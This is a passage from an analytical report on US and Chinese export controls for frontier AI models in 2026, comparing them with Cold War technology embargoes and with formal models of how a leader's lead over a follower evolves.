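The limits on employees could put a developer at a disadvantage to Chinese competitors if it uses its newest model for its own research, because it might have to do without that model for part of the review. Axios also found it unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. A day later The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

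Critics on the left and the right describe the US controls as a de facto licensing system. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amount to one. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls it "a licensing system in disguise". This seems a fair description of what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June, though two companies' experience over one summer is limited evidence. Congress has not written the arrangement into law. The main bills on frontier models were still proposals as of early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

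### American measures against distillation

The US government has also taken steps against distillation, which are more clearly about competition with other developers. An April 2026 memorandum, NSTM-4, and a House bill, H.R. 8283, both address it. Neither creates a licence requirement, because the memorandum sets policy for officials and the bill has not become law.

In July 2026 the government threatened sanctions and designations on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled items without a licence. S&P Global reported in mid-July that BIS had added no organisations to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

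A designation would also be poorly suited to preventing distillation, because it restricts exports, and on BIS's older view a hosted model's answers are not exports. A listed company could lose access to American chips and software but face no legal barrier to querying an American model. American AI companies' own bans on Chinese customers, and their ability to detect customers who use false identities, would then matter more than the list.

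### China's measures

China's first step, in May 2026, was to curb foreign travel by AI researchers, which makes it harder for them to share what they know abroad or take jobs there. The US government has tried to limit the spread of knowledge to foreigners by restricting what they may see in American laboratories.

In July 2026 Chinese officials held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their models. The companies could lose foreign users such as Airbnb if China imposes these limits.

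The draft export controls of 16 October 2026 are milder than the talks might have suggested. They would add 23 AI technologies to the state's export catalogue, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft does not restrict hosted access, and it exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. AsiaOne reported that licensing would also become simpler for open-source exports, and that the commerce ministry expected most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

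Nobody would therefore have to withdraw a model they had already published. The draft would mainly affect private deals, such as installing an unpublished model in a customer's data centre abroad or selling the know-how behind it. It could also affect future models if officials refused permission to release them openly, but so far they have not.

Until the final list takes effect, companies must register in advance any exports of the technologies listed in the draft, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Registration gives officials a record of who is sending what abroad, which they would need for stricter controls later.

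### The two systems compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished weights | Licence rule of January 2025, unenforced since May 2025 | Permission needed to deploy restricted models abroad (draft, October 2026) |
| Published weights | Exempt from the 2025 rule and left out of the 2026 framework | Exempt once public, with simpler licensing for open-source exports (draft) |
| Hosted access | Foreigners barred from two models in June 2026; order lifted after 18 days | Exempt in the draft, though officials discussed limits with three companies |
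| Researchers | Licence needed to show controlled technology to foreign staff | Curbs on foreign travel (May 2026) |
| New releases | Voluntary review of up to 30 days for the most capable closed models | Advance registration of exports of listed technologies |
| Who has felt it most | Anthropic and OpenAI | AI researchers, and developers that export listed technologies |
| Form | Private letters, requests and an unpublished framework | A public draft list and private talks |

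Neither government restricts published weights, although these are the easiest thing for a rival to take. They differ most on hosted access, which the United States has restricted more than China has proposed to. The American system is also harder to predict, because companies can't read the framework and may learn of a new restriction by letter. Exporters can at least see from China's draft which technologies are at issue.

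### Do these measures confirm the prediction?

Hogarth and Aschenbrenner were right that governments would intervene. The US government took one of the world's most capable models off the market without a new law, and then influenced when a second company could launch its own model.

The prediction was less accurate about motive. Leading countries were expected to restrict access to stop rivals from catching up, but the strongest American measures were mainly meant to prevent hacking. The best evidence is that the government lifted the June order after Anthropic blocked one way of misusing Fable and promised to cooperate on security. A government trying to slow China's AI research would have had little reason to accept those terms, because the new filter didn't stop people from using Fable to write research code or generate training data. The review under the executive order also begins with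 a test of hacking ability, and its early access gives defenders time to repair their systems.

The two motives overlap. One legal ground for the June letter was the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. A delay meant to give defenders time also delays a rival that wants to learn from the new model, but it delays American customers too, so it doesn't necessarily widen the American lead. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. Sacks wrote "This is how you lose the AI race" when Moonshot released its Kimi K3 in July.

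The American measures aimed most directly at China's progress have been much weaker, with chip controls the main exception. BIS stopped enforcing the weights rule before companies had to comply, and the steps against distillation have consisted of a memorandum, a bill and a threat. This pattern suggests that officials will accept heavy burdens for a short time to deal with a security scare, but have been reluctant to impose lasting ones on American developers to hold China back.

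China's measures fit the prediction in a different way. China has less of a lead to protect, but it has researchers and unpublished methods that foreign companies want, and the travel curbs protect both. The October draft gives the state a say over some exports while leaving Chinese companies free to win users abroad, as one would expect from a country still trying to catch up. The commerce ministry also listed preventing misuse among its aims.

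The two governments have begun to talk about misuse. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account called for keeping AI under human control, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Neither statement dealt with access to each other's models.

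## The Cold War comparison and the record of earlier technology denial

People who speak of an "AI cold war" mean that the AI rivalry between the United States and China is coming to resemble the American rivalry with the Soviet Union. In this picture, the world splits into two technological blocs, each side refuses to sell its best technology to the other, laboratories work in secret, both governments compete for the support of unaligned countries, and each side builds faster for fear of falling behind. Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer helped popularise the phrase in a 2018 article for *Wired*. In July 2026, after reports that Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to their models, Semafor wrote that both countries were looking to put up a "silicon curtain" around their most advanced technology.

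Much of the Cold War comparison fits the rivalry between the United States and China. Both governments restrict technology, laboratories have become more secretive, and China presents its open models to lower-income countries as a tool for development. But the world is less clearly divided into two blocs. Semafor noted that many American businesses have come to depend on cheap Chinese AI. Galeev and Sastry report in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that Soviet-made computers, by contrast, rarely crossed borders even within the Eastern bloc.

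Some critics think the comparison is dangerous as well as inexact. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could tempt developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, whether or not a race was under way. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that companies and politicians use the race to justify dismantling safety rules. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo summarises his work with Alvin Graylin, which argues that nobody can win an AI arms race and that many are already losing from it. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Triolo thinks a government might attack its rival's data centres, especially if it can't tell how close the rival is to AGI. He also thinks China might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made.

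CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many overlapping AI contests among many countries rather than a single race, because AI is software with many uses, more like electricity than a battleship.

These arguments are mostly about whether leaders should think in Cold War terms. The Cold War also provides evidence, because the United States spent more than four decades trying to keep technology from a rival.

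### How the embargo on the Soviet bloc worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, operated from January 1950 until 1994. Its members, which were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, restricted exports to the Soviet Union, its allies and communist China. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, part of a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as an informal body that was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish members who broke its rules. In the early years, American aid to Western Europe gave Washington some leverage, but that aid shrank after 1955.

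CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses. The industrial list caused most of the arguments and had three grades. Members agreed not to sell List I items without special permission. They could sell List II items up to a fixed quantity. They could sell List III items freely, but had to watch how the buyer used them and report the sale.

A company that wanted to sell a banned item asked its government to request an exception. Delegates considered these requests every week in Paris, and approval had to be unanimous. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States wanted a stricter embargo than any other member did, yet it accounted for about half of the exceptions, probably because computers were often on the list and American companies made the best ones.

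The length of CoCom's list followed politics. It grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, fell to 118 in 1958, and later settled at around 150. Members also removed items as the technologies aged. *Terms for Soviet access to Western computer technology* (1988), a draft essay in the archive of Stanford's AI laboratory, puts the average time before CoCom lifted its restrictions on a computer technology at five years. The computer embargo was therefore a rolling delay, in which Soviet buyers could legally obtain older machines but not the newest ones.

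The Soviets also obtained a great deal of foreign technology illegally. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal it, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025). In the best-known case, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

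### How far behind Soviet computing was

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) gives the most detailed estimates. It measures the capability lag directly by comparing the dates on which American and Soviet manufacturers first delivered equivalent civilian products.

| Technology | Soviet lag |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
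| Mainframes | 7 to 8 years |
| Magnetic disk systems | About 10 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years (American delivery in 1976, no Soviet equivalent expected before 1985) |

Comparing first deliveries understated the American lead over the Soviet Union. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. The agency thought that accounting for quality and volume would add at least several years to that lead.

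Soviet and East European engineers modelled their Ryad mainframes on IBM's machines, which saved them much of the research and most of the cost of writing software. The first and second generations each reached customers seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts. Judged by those dates, the Soviet Union advanced about as fast as IBM but did not narrow the gap.

American agencies disagreed about how far the Soviet Union trailed in chips. Lind and Mastanduno report that the Defense Department calculated that theft and smuggling had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years in the mid-1980s. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites a 1986 CIA report that put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind. The agencies may have been measuring different things, since a country can make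 a few good chips years before it can make them reliably in bulk. The Defense Department was also arguing for tighter controls at the time, and evidence of a shrinking lead supported that argument.

### Whether the embargo caused the lag

Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls were partly responsible for an American lead of two to five years in electronics, though he was judging his own programme. The economist Philip Hanson, who had no such stake, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military technology.

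The evidence that the embargo made technology more expensive to get is firmer. *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 study by an expert panel of the National Academies, drew on documents that a Soviet defector passed to French intelligence. The documents show that the Soviet Union allocated the equivalent of well over $1 billion to collecting Western equipment and documents in 1980 alone. The panel concluded that controls slowed Soviet acquisition and raised its price. Merton adds that Soviet diplomats lobbied hard against the controls, which they would hardly have done if the controls had made no difference.

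But most analysts blamed the planned economy. The CIA's 1985 report lists nine reasons for the lag in computing, and export controls are not among them. Factory managers had to meet production quotas and gained little by trying anything new. Secrecy kept engineers from learning about each other's work, and officials feared that computers would loosen their control of information. In a 1986 report, the CIA called export controls only "possibly" a factor in the chip gap.

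The fate of the technology that did get through supports this view. A Japanese company built the Soviet Union a complete factory for plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that resists radiation. It handed the factory over in Yerevan in December 1976, the same year it stopped making that kind of memory itself. In its first 18 months the factory produced less than 5% of its designed output because Soviet metals were too poor. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found that 85% of design offices were still copying drawings by hand. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer.

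Western Europe had nearly free access to American technology and no central planning, yet many of its computer companies struggled to compete with American ones. Some of the Soviet lag would therefore have existed even without an embargo or a planned economy.

A planned economy could still make some use of foreign knowledge. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, studied reports from East German informants in the West between 1970 and 1989 and compared sectors by total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used. They estimate that without espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Relatively few high-quality reports produced most of the gain, which was largest in sectors already close to the West German technological frontier. Export bans do little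 to stop this kind of leak, as the 1987 panel recognised.

The planned economy probably accounts for most of the Soviet lag, and the embargo plausibly lengthened it in electronics, but nobody has shown by how much. No similar planned economy traded freely with the West, so historians have no comparison case. The lag mattered less to the Soviet armed forces than to everyone else, because they had first claim on scarce computers and engineers. The 1987 panel found some Soviet military equipment as modern as the West's.

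The embargo also had economic costs for the countries that imposed it. The panel found that American companies lost sales because of licensing delays and uncertainty, and that some customers turned to suppliers elsewhere. Merton gives the later example of satellite technology, on which Congress tightened controls to keep it from China. The American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. The tighter controls date from 1999, so they can't explain the whole fall, but European competitors gained from them.

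### The secret of the atomic bomb

American atomic secrecy was much stricter. The government owned the laboratories, the factories and the bombs, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the first bomb. Officials also tried to restrict other kinds of knowledge. According to Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, they began by asking for voluntary limits on technical data, while two senators wanted the Espionage Act to cover radar.

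The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, from the first test in July 1945 to the Soviet test in August 1949. The CIA attributed the Soviet weapon to stolen Western secrets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely followed it. But Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build a reactor and separate plutonium from its spent fuel, which took years.

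The United States changed course in 1953, when President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology under an international agency, a programme called Atoms for Peace. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. Even so, most countries have no bomb. Nuclear controls now depend less on keeping bomb designs secret than on tracking uranium and plutonium, which are hard to produce and which inspectors can measure.

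### Encryption software in the 1990s

The United States long treated strong encryption as a munition. In the 1990s it generally let companies export mass-market encryption software only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found such a key in eight days by trying values on ordinary workstations. Americans could buy software with 128-bit keys, which have 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values, far too many to search this way.

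American export controls in the 1990s barely delayed anyone determined to get strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. Companies in other countries also sold strong encryption. Ordinary foreign users waited longer because popular American browsers gave them weaker encryption by default for much of the decade.

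The US government moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and lifted most of the remaining limits in 2000. By then strong encryption software was available almost everywhere, and the controls were mainly hurting American sellers. They also weakened security at home long after they were lifted. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old, weak export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick a browser into using them.

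In 1987, the National Academies panel concluded in *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* that governments could not practically control "technological commodities", meaning products such as memory chips that companies make in huge volumes and sell everywhere. Software is even harder to control, because anyone with one copy can make more.

### Where the Cold War comparison breaks down

Copying has become much easier for some technologies and not for others. Soviet engineers needed seven or eight years to reproduce an IBM mainframe, but anyone who gets hold of a model's weights can copy the file in hours, and the copy works as well as the original. Advanced chips are closer to the mainframe. The 1987 panel thought that reverse-engineering dense chips was generally unproductive, and that a few key pieces of manufacturing equipment were worth far more to the Soviet Union than the chips.

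Physical bottlenecks therefore still matter. Dodge and Hochberg name the machines that print circuits onto silicon, advanced packaging, electricity and skilled engineers as the points where a government can slow a rival's AI. But a bottleneck can be partial. China's leading chipmaker lacked the newest printing machines and made advanced chips with older ones, though fewer of the chips were usable. Lind and Mastanduno also cite an estimate that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's weaker H800 chips to match 1,000 H100s. Chips are also easier to smuggle than mainframes because a few fit in a shoebox.

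Private ownership makes AI more like Cold War computing than like the atomic bomb. A government can keep a secret it owns, but to control a company's product it has to overrule people who want to sell it. Under CoCom, American and West German companies helped build the Soviet Union's most advanced chip factory. Among AI companies, Nvidia wants to sell to China, but Triolo describes OpenAI and Anthropic as driving forces behind the restrictions.

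Economic ties are the largest change since the Cold War. Exports to the Soviet bloc were less than 1% of American exports in 1985, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* attributes CoCom's success partly to the bloc's economic isolation. China, by contrast, is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which are part of the chip supply chain. China also has leverage to retaliate that the Soviet Union never had. In August 2025 the Trump administration again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals.

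Researchers move between the United States and China far more than they moved between the United States and the Soviet Union. Galeev and Sastry describe Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American engineers who went to work in the Soviet Union, as rare exceptions. Today, Chinese companies recruit from the world's leading chip firms, and American AI laboratories employ many Chinese nationals. The 1987 panel warned that restricting foreign researchers could slow American innovation, at a time when the United States had far fewer of them.

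Verification is harder for models than for missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, but as Dodge and Hochberg observe, the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They conclude that arms control for AI can't work. This is too sweeping for chips, which governments could in principle count. Galeev and Sastry favour a chip registry because American officials don't know where exported chips are. Russia Matters' *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI* argues that the intrusive monitoring AI agreements would need is hard to reconcile with a cold war atmosphere, so the rivalry may prevent the agreements that would make it safer.

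Lind and Mastanduno also stress that China, unlike the Soviet Union, makes good use of foreign technology. It now supplies about 80% of the world's solar cell exports and a similar share of the world's lithium-ion batteries. They conclude that controls will work less well than they did against the Soviet Union and may even speed up Chinese innovation.

Controls could also hurt China more than they hurt the Soviet Union. Denying the Soviet Union a computer did it little harm if the machine would have sat unused, whereas a Chinese laboratory would put every extra chip to work. A capable rival finds substitutes more easily but loses more when there are none. The Hoover Institution judges that China absorbs American technology better than the Soviet Union did but suffers from some of the same organisational problems. We therefore can't tell from the Soviet record how much controls slow China.

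### What the old cases suggest for chips, weights and hosted access

Chips most resemble the manufacturing equipment on CoCom's lists and, to a lesser extent, plutonium, because a rival that knows exactly how they work still has to make them. Past controls on such goods delayed rivals by years at best, constantly let goods through, and needed the cooperation of every country that could supply them. If CoCom is a guide, controls on chipmaking equipment should outlast controls on the chips, because a factory can keep producing chips after a smuggled one has worn out.

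Published weights resemble encryption software, because once they are abroad, only the next release can be controlled. Unpublished weights are more like the design of the bomb, a secret that few people hold and that one thief can carry away. Their theft is more alarming for the owner, though, because stolen weights are closer to a finished weapon than to a blueprint. The Soviet Union still had to build the factories after Fuchs's information saved it research, whereas a thief with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them.

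Hosted access has no good Cold War precedent. CoCom dealt with goods that the buyer kept, so an embargo imposed after a sale came too late. A company can cut off a hosted model in minutes, and the customer keeps only the answers it has already received. The nearest parallel is servicing. The companies that sold the milling machines to the Soviet Union kept updating the machines' software between 1982 and 1984, and the US government has pressed the Dutch company ASML to stop servicing its chipmaking machines in China.

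AI also changes faster than Cold War computing did. CoCom reviewed its lists every three or four years, which was tolerable when a Soviet mainframe arrived seven years after IBM's. A government that reviewed its list of AI models as rarely would mostly be restricting obsolete ones. It can act faster, as Washington did in June 2026, but sudden restrictions hurt exporters. In the 1970s, exporters complained of "light switch" diplomacy, in which the White House turned trade on and off in response to Soviet behaviour, and they struggled to sign contracts because customers could not count on delivery.

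## What formal models of a leader and a follower predict

Soviet mainframes stayed seven to eight years behind IBM's from one generation to the next. A short equation shows how a follower can keep pace with a leader without catching up, and what happens when the leader makes copying harder.

### A small model of the gap

Let G be the gap between the leader's best model and the follower's, in points on some scale of capability. Suppose it changes like this:

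dG/dt = (gL − gF) − s·G

Here gL is the number of points the leader gains in a year, and gF is the number the follower would gain unaided. The last term stands for spillovers, the progress a follower makes because the leader got there first. If s is 0.75 a year, a follower 8 points behind gains an extra 6 points a year. This extra gain shrinks as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy.

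The gap stops changing when spillovers exactly make up for the follower's slower pace. That happens at

G* = (gL − gF) / s

As an illustration, suppose gL is 14 points a year, roughly the recent pace of the best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The values gF = 8 and s = 0.75 are invented. The gap then settles at (14 − 8) / 0.75 = 8 points. The leader gains that much in about seven months, which is how far behind the follower stays. The follower gains 8 points a year by itself and 6 through spillovers, matching the leader's 14.

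If the leader's government halves s to 0.375, the follower's pace drops at once from 14 points a year to 11, and the gap starts to widen towards 16 points. But a wider gap leaves more to copy, so the follower gradually speeds up again.

| Years after the restriction | Gap (points) | Lag (months) | Follower's pace (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 11.9 |
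| 2 | 12.2 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 14.8 | 12.7 | 13.5 |
| Long run | 16.0 | 13.7 | 14.0 |

The restriction permanently lengthens the lag but slows the rival only during the transition. The follower loses 8 points once and then moves at the leader's speed again. After one year, the lag would have grown by less than a third of its eventual increase. After ten years, the rival's pace would show almost no slowdown.

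The follower's long-run pace depends only on the leader's, as long as some spillovers remain and the follower would be slower without them. A government could permanently slow the rival only by slowing its own developers or by closing every spillover channel at once. With every channel closed (s = 0), the follower would stay at 8 points a year and the gap would grow by 6 points every year.

Chip controls mainly affect gF. If they cut it from 8 to 6 and leave spillovers unchanged, the gap settles at 10.7 points, a lag of about nine months, and the follower again ends up advancing 14 points a year.

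The equation's weakest assumption is that a follower twice as far behind gains twice as much from the leader. Glitz and Meyersson found that East German espionage helped most in sectors already close to the West German technological frontier. A follower that is too far behind may not be able to use what it copies.

### How each side might react

So far, only the restriction has changed gL and gF. In practice, a rival that can copy less has a reason to do more of its own research, and the leader may lose foreign revenue and ideas. The table shows the effects of such reactions.

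| Case | gL | gF | s | Gap after one year | Long-run gap | Long-run lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 14 | 8 | 0.75 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7 months |
| Spillovers halve, nobody reacts | 14 | 8 | 0.375 | 10.5 | 16.0 | 14 months |
| Spillovers halve, rival does more research | 14 | 11 | 0.375 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7 months |
| Spillovers halve, rival speeds up, leader slows | 12 | 10 | 0.375 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 5 months |

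The restriction's effect is canceled if the rival speeds up by three points a year, or if the rival's speedup and the leader's slowdown add up to three points a year. A weaker restriction is easier to cancel. If the government cut s by only a tenth, a combined reaction of 0.6 points a year would be enough.

In the last row, the rival's pace falls permanently from 14 points a year to 12, because the leader it copies has slowed. The leader has also lost a third of its lead, but an official who asked only whether the rival had slowed would call this a success.

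The rival's reaction would probably take time. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps how countries build up the chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers that AI needs. In its diagram, a shortage prompts investment, and the new capacity arrives after a delay that differs by input. If the rival's three extra points arrive two years after the restriction, the gap first widens to 12.2 points, then falls back to 10 over the next two years and keeps closing. That temporary gain matters mainly to someone who expects the decisive models within four years.

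Clancy and Naugle also point out that a country with plenty of chips can still run short of the electricity or water to use them. Denying a rival more chips would then do little. Their diagram is symmetrical, so the rival can also try to degrade the leader's inputs. They have not yet quantified any of these links.

How hard the rival tries may also depend on how threatened it feels. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the view that a country should speed up its own AI development and slow its competitors'. Its supporters see a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, so racing gives the higher payoff whatever the other country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the choices aren't independent, because a country that races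 makes its opponent more likely to race. If they are right, a restriction that looks like an attempt to win the race could raise gF by more than its direct economic effects alone would.

### Whether a safe lead makes the leader lazy

The leader could also slow down because it no longer has anyone close behind it. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models this for ordinary industries. Each industry has two firms, and every innovation cuts a firm's costs by a fixed proportion. A firm innovates more often if it spends more on research. A firm that has fallen behind must catch up before it can take the lead. If its research effort is x, it catches up at the rate x + h, where h is the ease of imitation. So h plays the same role as s, except that the follower closes the whole gap at once.

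Easier imitation has two opposite effects on growth. Firms expect to keep any new lead for a shorter time, so they try less hard to win one. But firms are also level with each other more often, and level firms have the most to gain from pulling ahead.

Aghion and colleagues get exact results for very large innovations, where a firm one step ahead already earns nearly all the profit there is and stops doing research. Let x₀ be the effort of each firm when they are level and x₁ the effort of a firm that trails. The frontier then advances by

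2x₀(x₁ + h) / (2x₀ + x₁ + h)

steps a year. With one set of invented profits and a 5% discount rate, that is 0.43 steps a year without imitation, 0.49 when h is 0.5, and 0.29 when h is 3. Aghion and colleagues prove that in this case a little imitation always raises growth, while a great deal drives it towards zero. In their general model, the same pattern holds except when competition is already close to perfect.

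A government that cuts off imitation could therefore slow or speed up progress at its own frontier, depending on how much imitation there was to begin with. The risk that the leader will ease off seems small in AI at the moment, because an American laboratory that no longer worried about Chinese copies would still face competition from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The risk would be more serious if Washington merged the laboratories into one project, as Aschenbrenner expected.

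### Openness and secrecy

Bostrom considered a similar trade-off, without equations, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" to mean promptly releasing source code and publishing ideas. He thought a developer who chose to be more open would plausibly speed up AI progress overall. He was less sure about a rule that forced everyone to be open, because companies might invest less in research if they couldn't profit from it.

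He was more confident that openness would bring competitors closer together. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their compute and data. In the gap equation, openness raises s, and any remaining gap comes from the difference between gL and gF. Chip controls would then be the main remaining way to slow a rival.

Two of Bostrom's points about incentives make restriction look less effective than the gap equation does. Companies do original research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the ability to understand and use other people's discoveries. If the same is true of countries, s and gF are linked, and a rival that responds to a restriction by doing more research also gets better at using whatever still leaks out. If the rival's extra research in the third row of the table above also raised s from 0.375 back to 0.5, the gap would settle at 6 points, below where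 it started.

A government that imposes secrecy may also make it harder for its laboratories to hire the best people, which would lower gL. AI researchers like to work where they can publish, because publishing builds their reputation. The argument was stronger in 2017, when most leading companies published freely. Laboratories have since become much more secretive and still recruit well, though high pay has presumably helped.

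### When extra compute buys less

In the gap equation, every point of capability counts the same. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leader's extra compute adds less and less capability, so developers with small budgets will end up with models nearly as good as the best.

They compare two developers who both start with $1,000 for training. One keeps that budget, and the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Both also benefit from chips that do 1.4 times as much per dollar each year and from algorithms that become 2.8 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues measure performance by "loss", which is lower the better a model predicts text. It depends on effective compute C as follows:

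L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute gets the loss below 1.7. As the big spender approaches that floor, it has less left to gain, and the small developer narrows the gap. With these numbers, the big spender's advantage is 0.12 after one year, peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years, and falls to 0.09 after ten.

The time lag, by contrast, keeps growing. After ten years, the small developer has as much effective compute as the big one had after about five, so it trails by nearly five years. A follower can be years behind the leader and still perform almost as well, so a long lag does not prove that a restriction is working.

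The convergence also depends on both developers sharing every improvement in algorithms, which a restriction would try to prevent. If the small developer benefited only from cheaper chips, the same formula would put the big spender's peak advantage at 0.55 instead of 0.20, and the peak would come after nearly six years. That is an extreme case, since a real follower would make some improvements itself. But it shows that Gundlach and colleagues' argument is mostly about unequal budgets and barely addresses what happens when developers stop sharing improvements in algorithms.

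They are also unsure whether the result holds for models that learn from reinforcement learning or from data generated by other models, because these models can go beyond imitating human text. Bengio and colleagues found that such methods account for much of the recent progress. Even a small difference in loss might decide a contest between adversaries, such as hackers and defenders.

### How long the leader could afford to stop

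One use for a lead is to pause and check that a new system is safe. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses the same gap equation to ask how long a leader could stand still before the follower drew level. If both sides' research speeds are constant, the answer is

T = ln(1 + s·G/gF) / s

With the invented values above, the follower is seven months behind but takes about nine months (T) to catch up, because spillovers shrink as it gets closer and it has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

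Gan uses two figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: the follower is six months behind the leader and would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. Together they imply that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from spillovers. This share is sensitive to the assumed lag. In a simpler version of the model with constant research speeds, it is 94% with a four-month lag, 80% with a six-month lag, and 58% with an eight-month lag.

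In Gan's full model, halving spillovers lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, which stands in for chip controls, lengthens it to 13.5. These increases are modest beside the doubling of the gap in the first table because Gan starts the follower six months behind in every case, so the gap has no time to widen before the leader stops. He does not consider what either measure would cost or whether a government could carry it out.

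He also shows why the size of a lead is a poor guide to how much time a leader has to respond if a follower breaks out. Suppose both countries agree to stop improving their models but keep installing chips. The gap stays the same, but a follower that secretly resumed work would have more computing power the longer it waited. It would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 if it resumed after two years. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months even at the start. Chip controls could therefore give a leader more time to respond to a breakout even if they did not change the measured lag.

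### How a lead affects willingness to take risks

A leader may choose to give up some of its lead to be more careful, which lowers gL. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. It then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. All teams have the same level of "enmity", which is how much each would mind a rival's success.

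When each team knows every team's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If a restriction doubled the lead, safety would rise to 0.8, but if it also doubled the enmity, safety would stay at 0.4. Supporters of restriction tend to count on the larger lead and critics worry about the added enmity, but the model does not determine which effect is larger.

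Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and 67% if both teams know both capabilities.

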